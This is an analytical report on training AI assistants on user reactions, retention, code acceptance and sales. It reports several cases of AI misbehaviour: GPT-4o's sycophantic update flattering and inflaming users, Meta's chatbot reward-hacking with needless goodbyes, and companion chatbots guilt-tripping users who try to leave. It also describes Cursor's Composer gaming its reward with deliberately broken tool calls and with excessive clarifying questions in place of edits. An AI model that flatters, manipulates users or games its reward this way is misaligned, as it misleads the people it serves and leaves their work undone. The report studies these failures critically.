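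In the United States, the FTC relies on its general power against unfair and deceptive practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. For subscriptions that renew unless the customer objects, the Act requires sellers to state the terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. A broader FTC rule would have required cancelling to be as easy as joining, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. The Amazon settlement imposes similar duties on that one company, which last ten years according to Proskauer's *Beyond the Click to Cancel Rule*.

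Test results can also be used as evidence against the company that ran the tests. The FTC used Amazon's experiments to argue that executives knew clearer pages would prevent unwanted sign-ups. Judge Chun ruled that two of the three executives would be personally liable if Amazon was, because they had known of the alleged problems or been recklessly indifferent to them. A company that tests a clearer page and rejects it may be in a weaker legal position than one that never tested one.

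The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and its preamble covers designs that do so "on purpose or in effect". A platform therefore can't defend a misleading button by showing that it chose the button through an A/B test and nobody meant to mislead. Other EU consumer law applies to ordinary online shops. Since June 2026, it has required many businesses that sell online to provide a button for withdrawing from a contract. They only have to provide it during the legal withdrawal period, usually 14 days, so a customer who discovers a forgotten subscription months later has to rely on other rules.

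## What happened when assistants were tuned on thumbs-up and emoji reactions?

Websites mostly used reactions to choose among pages and posts that people had made. The developer of an AI assistant can also train the model to write responses that earn those reactions. OpenAI did this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and withdrew the model within days. Meta did it with heart emoji and presented the method as promising, although its most heavily trained model sometimes said goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation.

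### OpenAI's account

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the incident. OpenAI updated the model every few months. Engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single candidate. The April candidate made more use of user feedback, changed how ChatGPT used its memory of a user, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

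One of OpenAI's changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. A user asks about a weak business plan. The primary reward gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.7. If the thumbs reward has weight $w$, the totals are

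$$\text{frank: } 1.0+0.2w,\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.8+0.7w.$$

The frank reply scores higher as long as $w$ is below 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, it leads by 1.06 to 1.01, so the thumbs reward looks safe. If some other change adds 0.1 to the flattering reply's score, the frank reply still leads by 1.0 to 0.9 without the thumbs reward. With both changes, the flattering reply wins by 1.11 to 1.06, and training starts to favour flattery.

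OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts who tried it by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease because users had responded well.

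The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since changed how it approves new models.

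The company first said it had missed the problem because it focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account published days later, it added that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. The difference affects how to prevent a repeat. A longer test would help if users eventually tire of flattery, but if they go on liking it, the same measures would produce the same result after a year.

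### What The New York Times reported

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the April update and chose a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety to A/B test. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI says only that it looks at "usage patterns" in its tests, and it gives no result for return visits.

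The reporting also says that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but then OpenAI left something important out of its account.

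If the employees are right about return visits, HH also did well on a measure supported by earlier evidence. Bing's experience and Kleinberg and colleagues' model both suggest that return visits are a better measure than activity within a visit. But the model assumes that users can predict how much a visit will benefit them. Someone who believes an assistant's praise for a bad business plan will overestimate the value of asking it again, and may deliberately return.

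After the launch, OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The model had just won with users in the test, but the reaction at launch may have differed because the test averaged over everyone in it, while the complaints came from people who post about AI. Users may also value praise less when they see everyone getting it. A user in a small test might believe ChatGPT when it calls an idea brilliant, but after a full launch the same user sees on social media that it praises other people's ideas just as highly. A test on a small share of users can't measure that effect. Neither account includes the test's size or length, or whether ratings and return visits fell after the launch, so HH may still have been winning on its metrics when OpenAI withdrew it.

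OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI kept GG for its gains in maths, science and coding. Because GG predates the thumbs reward added in April, that reward can't be the only cause of the sycophancy. The employees who investigated concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which agrees with the company's account. However, OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward.

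The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain cases spread over several months. The cases are more relevant to GG and the other models from that period, but we can't tell from individual cases how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

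### Meta trains a chatbot on hearts

Unlike the OpenAI incident, Meta's experiment compared models that differed only in how much weight their training gave to a user reaction. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues chose this signal because there was enough of it, its meaning seemed clear, and it correlated with users returning to the product. Thumbs-up reactions also correlated with returning, but less strongly.

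Hearts were rare, and people left them mostly on personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which they were bonding with the chatbot, often as a friendly way to end the chat. The reward model learned to recognize such replies fairly well, scoring a reply with a heart above one without about 85 percent of the time. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because people seldom left a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this.

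They then trained three versions of the chatbot, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed. During training the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and the update made it more likely to write replies like the best one.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on risky prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
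| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. The original chatbot answered a thank-you by wishing the user a wonderful rest of the day, while a high-scoring reply wished for "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

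Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by about 4 percent with the smaller weight and 16 percent with the larger one. These percentages are hard to interpret because adding a constant to every reward score would change them without changing how the replies compare. The difference between two scores is more informative. By the formula for reward models given earlier, the gap of 0.07 with the smaller weight means that an annotator would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 52 percent of the time, and the gap of 0.25 with the larger weight means about 56 percent. These figures are rough because they treat an average gap as if it applied to every prompt, but they suggest a small loss from the smaller weight and a noticeable one from the larger.

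The chatbot's goodbyes are the clearest case of reward hacking. People often left a heart as they finished a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, even when the user wasn't leaving. In one conversation a user typed gibberish several times, and each time the version trained with the larger weight on hearts wished the user well and said "Bye!" Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

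Meta's chatbot steered conversations toward an end, which is the opposite of what people usually fear from a product trained on engagement. HH, by contrast, pushed too hard to keep them going. Training on a reaction moves a model towards whatever happens to accompany that reaction, and users tended to send hearts at the end of conversations.

The word "bye" explains little of the increase in hearts, though. The share of replies containing it rose by about 2 percentage points. If those replies were still twice as likely as others to earn a heart, the extra ones would raise total hearts by only about 2 percent, compared with the 28 percent that Meta measured. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone, and it is much harder to say whether those are hacking or an improvement. Someone role-playing with a chatbot may enjoy it more when it's cheerful.

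### How certain is the increase in hearts?

Meta's significance test, as noted earlier, treated every prompt as if it came from a different person. With about a million prompts per group, the original chatbot got roughly 1,000 hearts and the other two got about 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain therefore rests on fewer than 100 extra hearts. Dividing the difference in rates by its standard error gives

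$$z=\frac{0.000097}{0.0000458}\approx 2.12,$$

and a result is significant at the 5 percent level if $z$ is above 1.96. If the true variance is $V$ times what Meta assumed, $z$ shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{V}$. The result stops being significant once

$$V>\left(\frac{2.12}{1.96}\right)^2\approx 1.17.$$

Very little repetition would be needed to reach that point. Suppose nine out of ten people who leave hearts leave one, and the tenth leaves two. When only a small share of users leave any, repeated hearts multiply the variance of the total by the average squared number of hearts divided by the average number. Here that factor is $1.3/1.1\approx 1.18$, which is enough.

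The larger gain has a $z$ of about 5.9 and remains significant until $V$ reaches about 9. $V$ would be that high only if everyone who left hearts left nine each, or if a few users left dozens each.

The smaller gain may still be real, since putting more weight on hearts produced more hearts, as expected if the training worked. The reward model had also predicted increases for both versions, with its average score rising 18 and 33 percent, but users' actual reactions rose by less in both cases. The comparison is rough because Meta trained the reward model on data with far more hearts than real traffic. Still, it fits the earlier warning that a predictor becomes less reliable when it also supplies the training reward.

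### Why people reward agreement

Training on heart reactions mostly changed the chatbot's tone, while the HH model also endorsed people's bad ideas. Researchers have tried to explain why users would reward such endorsements by comparing how people rate an assistant that takes their side with how they rate one that doesn't.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often assistants side with the user. It tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. It also tested them on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on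 average.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in all. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The software randomly assigned each person a model that took their side or one that didn't.

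| Effect of an affirming reply | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and those who got them were about 13 percent more willing to use the same source again. They often described an affirming model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they weren't necessarily rewarding it for being nice. People who think they are right will consider a reply that agrees with them accurate, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the person giving it has mistaken agreement for good judgment.

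The timing of a rating makes this worse, because users rate the reply before they apologize or refuse to, and so before they find out how the advice turns out. Some of the harm also falls on the other person in the conflict, who isn't in the conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to mention that person's point of view. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an affirming one.

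In one experiment, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making an assistant sound less friendly therefore won't remove the problem if it still takes the user's side.

The replies in the experiments either affirmed or criticized the user, with no neutral version, so the results can't separate a liking for agreement from a dislike of criticism. Also, nobody independently judged who was right in the real conflicts. Some of those participants may have been right, in which case the affirming model gave them better advice.

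### Do people like flattery or dislike being contradicted?

For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, and one that challenged the user. Without knowing which was which, 54.6 percent said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

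In another of their experiments, people rated a sycophantic assistant well above a neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives. A thumbs-up combines all of these. If two assistants give equally useful advice but one is better at making people feel understood, that one will get more thumbs-up, and a developer could easily conclude that its advice is better.

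The preference didn't wear off quickly either. In a three-week trial, 1,364 participants discussed personal problems every other day with an assigned assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant kept finding the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and they felt increasingly understood. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in the time people spent with others. A two- or three-week test based on conversation ratings would have favoured the sycophantic assistant throughout. People may still tire of flattery over a longer period, since Pandora's listeners took a year or more to adapt.

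But more flattery doesn't always bring higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of the same model. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept disputing the model's answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6 percent, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

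About 200 people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of these versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, and the quality of their finished emails was about the same whichever version they used.

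Each study had around 50 people per version, so it could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly half a standard deviation or more, and could have missed a moderate preference for extra flattery. Still, the results suggest that people punish an assistant for contradicting them more than they reward it for exaggerated agreement. That would make the ordinary version's sycophancy hard to remove, because each step towards accuracy would lower approval. It also makes HH's win more surprising, if OpenAI was comparing it with GG, which was already sycophantic. But OpenAI could have detected a much smaller preference, because even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a huge sample.

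### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Other work finds the same preference in the data used to train assistants. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, led by Mrinank Sharma, examined existing comparisons between pairs of replies and found that people were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's views, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

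This preference doesn't have to be strong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how a bias in people's comparisons passes into the reward model and then grows as the assistant trains on it. Suppose that people choose the agreeing reply 55 percent of the time, and that the assistant agrees with users half the time before training. By the formula for reward models, agreeing replies then score about 0.2 higher than the others. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies get one score and all other replies get another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

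$$e^{0.2k},$$

where $k$ measures how strongly training pursues the reward compared with the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At $k=5$ the assistant agrees about 73 percent of the time, and at $k=10$ about 88 percent. Raters who were nearly indifferent have produced an assistant that hardly ever disagrees.

Thumbs ratings from real use suggest that the bias extends beyond experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming a user's theory of being persecuted, or in which it made moral judgments or personal decisions on the user's behalf. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

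Ratings did fall when users noticed the harm. When people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, their conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But when people appeared to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Developers can therefore use thumbs ratings to detect some kinds of bad advice, but will miss others. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because the ratings apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

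### The case for training on reactions

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to want reaction data. The usual alternative is to pay annotators who follow written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgments may not reflect what everyday users care about, and that hearts come from the people the product is for. Users can also often tell whether a reply solved their problem, which an annotator comparing two replies to a stranger's question can't know. This holds at least for problems like a broken spreadsheet formula, though perhaps not for a quarrel with a friend.

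Reactions are also usable even though they don't come in pairs. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons and removed one reply from each pair to mimic thumbs on separate conversations. A reward model trained on the remaining replies was only about 3 percent less accurate at predicting which of two replies people preferred than one trained on the full pairs. This suggests that a company with millions of ratings loses little by not collecting comparisons.

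The best argument that hearts measure something lasting is their link with retention. New Meta AI users whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. These figures adjust for how many prompts people sent and how often they generated images. For someone with a 30 percent chance of coming back, 8 percent higher odds mean a chance of about 31.6 percent.

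But this is a correlation between users. People who already like chatbots may both leave more hearts and come back more often, just as heavy users of Office 365 both see more errors and stay longer. The version with the larger weight raised the rate of hearts from 0.1 to 0.128 percent. Even if hearts caused retention in proportion to the correlation, this increase of 0.028 percentage points would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02 percent. The real benefit could be larger if each heart represents many satisfied people who never react, but the increase in hearts doesn't show that anyone was more likely to return. Han and colleagues leave training on retention to future work.

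A developer can also use feedback more selectively than OpenAI did in April 2025. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more replies barely changed the share of harmful ones, so the reward model didn't strongly favour harmful replies, as raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it didn't correct the assistant's existing behaviour either.

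Another team at Meta, Nie and colleagues, was more cautious and left heart reactions out of the final system for the company's social chatbots, even though a warm tone is much of the chatbots' appeal. They write that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning "remains an open research question".

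## What happens when an assistant is tuned on retention, acceptance or sales?

Hearts and thumbs show how people feel about a reply, but a developer may care more about what people do next, such as whether they come back, keep the code an assistant wrote or buy something. In 2023, Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors and fictional characters, published A/B tests aimed at increasing return visits.

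### Chai's tests on return visits

Chai wanted people to still be using its app after 30 days. This is hard to train on directly because the result takes 30 days to arrive and isn't tied to any particular reply. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes the quicker signals the company used instead. A reply counted as good if the user kept the conversation going, didn't press the button for a different reply, or both. A reward model learned to predict these labels from millions of logged replies. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. This method didn't change the chatbot's weights, so it was milder than the reinforcement learning at OpenAI and Meta.

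In a 30-day A/B test, Chai gave separate groups of new users one of three reward models or none. The table shows the changes relative to the group without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Messages per conversation | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
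| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three models, the one that produced the longest conversations had the fewest users return. Chai usually tested conversation length first, over about twelve hours, and ran the slow retention test only on models that beat the previous best. The second model in the table would have failed the conversation-length test against the first, although it raised retention about twice as much.

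The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between 12 and 25 percent is probably real, while the gap between 25 and 30 percent could be chance. The reason for the larger gap is unclear. All three models reduced requests for a different reply by about the same amount, which suggests that avoiding bad replies doesn't explain it.

These percentages are relative. If 10 percent of users would normally be active on day 30, a gain of 30 percent makes that 13 percent. The gains grew over the month, so they weren't a novelty effect. Other figures in the paper are less reliable. The abstract reports that conversations became up to 70 percent longer, but the largest increase in the results is 54 percent, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. Some numbers in the draft are also still placeholders.

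Chai also trained reward models on users' star ratings. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84 percent of the replies they rated, so a four-star rating carried little information. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2 percent, which is within the margin of error, while one that predicted at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7 percent. Avoiding replies that users disliked lengthened conversations more than seeking top ratings did, perhaps because the chatbot was a small model by later standards and presumably made many obvious mistakes.

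None of Chai's measures shows whether using the app more made people better off. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often, but their table shows that longer conversations and more frequent returns don't always go together. A follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), still compares chatbots by retention, but it cautions that retention may not match what a company wants to know and adds time spent as a more direct measure of engagement. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, time spent is a worse guide than retention to whether people benefit, because people decide more deliberately whether to open an app than when to stop.

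### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

A good time to look for the harms of longer conversations is when someone tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found a farewell in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. An app can detect these farewells and try to persuade the person to stay.

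To see how often companion apps respond manipulatively when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
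|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, scored zero and was the only one of the six without paid extras. The audit can't show whether apps that profit from engagement train their chatbots to discourage users from leaving. Chai, which had published its methods for making chatbots more engaging, had the lowest rate of the five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover may object to a goodbye without any training on retention. Flourish also differs from the other apps in too many ways for its score to isolate the effect of the business model.

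The researchers then tested how people react to these replies. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received a randomly assigned reply. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
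|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one, but few people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. The hint made people curious, and some of the other replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Among a sample of those who sent another message, 75 percent repeated that they were leaving and 43 percent were polite despite the manipulation. A system that counts every message as engagement would count all of these responses as successes.

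People who read the guilt-laden and coercive replies were much more inclined to quit. The hint kept people longest and produced no significant rise in intentions to quit. A company that used retention as a guardrail might therefore drop those replies and keep the hint, just as mild dark patterns can pass a guardrail on complaints. The hint also worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't seem to require much of a relationship.

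The hint may still have drawbacks, though. The neutral reply in the second experiment, "Okay. That's all for now", was rather curt and may have put some people off too. The readers were also imagining a single exchange, and someone who hears "one more thing" every evening may tire of it. De Freitas and colleagues measured intentions to quit, not whether anyone did.

### OpenAI's goals for daily use

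OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published in August after the company withdrew its sycophantic update, says OpenAI doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. It says the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, says more directly, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

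Between these two statements, in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year.

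The goal doesn't contradict the statements. Daily active users counts each person once a day, however long they stay, and OpenAI said in its August statement that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. The number can also rise because of new sign-ups, a marketing campaign or a better image generator. In the terms used earlier for social media, raising this number was a company goal, and the reporting doesn't say that OpenAI used it as a training reward. But a company goal can influence which candidate model the company launches.

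OpenAI's reason for tracking return visits, that they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", is the weaker part of its position. Employees told the Times that people also came back more to HH, the version OpenAI withdrew. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, but OpenAI still can't assume that its most frequent users are the ones it helps most.

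### Training on the code people keep

Programmers react almost immediately to the code an assistant gives them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains on these reactions. It began with Tab, an autocomplete model that suggests the programmer's next change. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor released new versions every couple of hours so that it always trained on reactions to the latest one.

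Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when $p$, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25 percent, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance is lower. The real reward also depends on factors such as the suggestion's length.

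The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and programmers would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487, but a reward that counted only acceptances would hardly change.

In March 2026, Cursor described applying the same approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that developers can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer, so they prefer to train the model on real programmers' responses. Each cycle starts by collecting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's interactions with the current model. Software converts people's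 responses into rewards, and training uses these to adjust the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version only after it passes offline tests meant to catch anything that has become worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

Speed matters because a model trained on reactions to an older version would learn from mistakes it no longer makes. Cursor says it would also be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

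Cursor compared the result with the earlier model in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three improved modestly, but the company gives no sample size or margin of error. The new version was also faster, which may explain part of the improvement. At Chai, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 percent, so speed affects how people react regardless of the quality of a reply. An edit can also stay in the code either because it is good or because nobody has looked at it closely.

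### Composer's two ways around the reward

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. It calls tools to read files or run commands, and sometimes a call is malformed and fails. Cursor at first threw these examples out of the training data. Say that a successful task earns 1 and a failed one −1. On a task with a 20 percent chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

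$$0.2\times 1+0.8\times(-1)=-0.6,$$

while a broken call earns nothing at all, which is better. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

The other trick Composer learned was to ask the user to clarify instead of attempting a risky edit. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged too much caution, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilized, though it doesn't say exactly what it changed.

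Both problems arose because the model could choose an option that earned zero reward. Giving Tab zero reward for making no suggestion was useful, because a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing. But when Composer chooses a zero-reward option instead of fixing a bug, the user still needs the bug fixed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in simulated tasks. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, they say, whereas people with work to finish complain, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument holds for problems that get in the user's way, such as broken calls and needless questions, which also changed rates that Cursor could monitor. It is less convincing for code that looks fine, stays in the project and fails six months later, because Composer gets most of its feedback within an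 hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects that to change as agents take on longer tasks, because people will then judge finished work, which gives fewer but clearer signals.

### From accepted code to released software

Code that programmers keep is still only an early step towards software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. These are the combined effects of adopting autocomplete, an agent that works alongside the developer and one that works alone:

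| Output | Change |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to the code) | +180% |
| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Releases | +30% |

Lines of code increased far more than any of these, to about 17 times the previous amount. Measures closer to finished software showed smaller gains.

Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the changes and decide what to release. Their estimates suggest that AI output is a poor substitute for that work, so producing more code helps less and less. In the four app marketplaces they looked at, more new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good, or people need time to find them.

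The study doesn't test models trained on acceptance. It also isn't a randomized experiment, so its results may partly reflect people adopting a new tool just as they start an ambitious project. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on their previous twelve weeks of activity and running the same analysis on tools without AI. If their results are roughly right, a company that trains on accepted edits is improving the step where AI already helps most. A 2.28 percent rise in edits that persist is a very poor measure of how much more software gets finished, and the extra edits could even add to reviewers' workload.

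### Sales as a signal in ChatGPT

Purchases are a less direct reaction to an assistant than accepted edits, but companies pay a great deal for them. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads below ChatGPT's answers to American adults on the free plan and its cheapest subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the system chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and their responses to earlier ads. Advertisers could pay per click starting in May, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, and the ad business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year.

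OpenAI learns about sales through software on the advertiser's website, which reports when someone who saw an ad goes on to buy. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that it selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes" and that advertisers can have their campaigns optimized for conversions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system turns the conversation into search queries to find possible ads, and a language model trained for the job nominates candidates. After checks on relevance, engagement and policy, an auction decides which ad appears and what it costs. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

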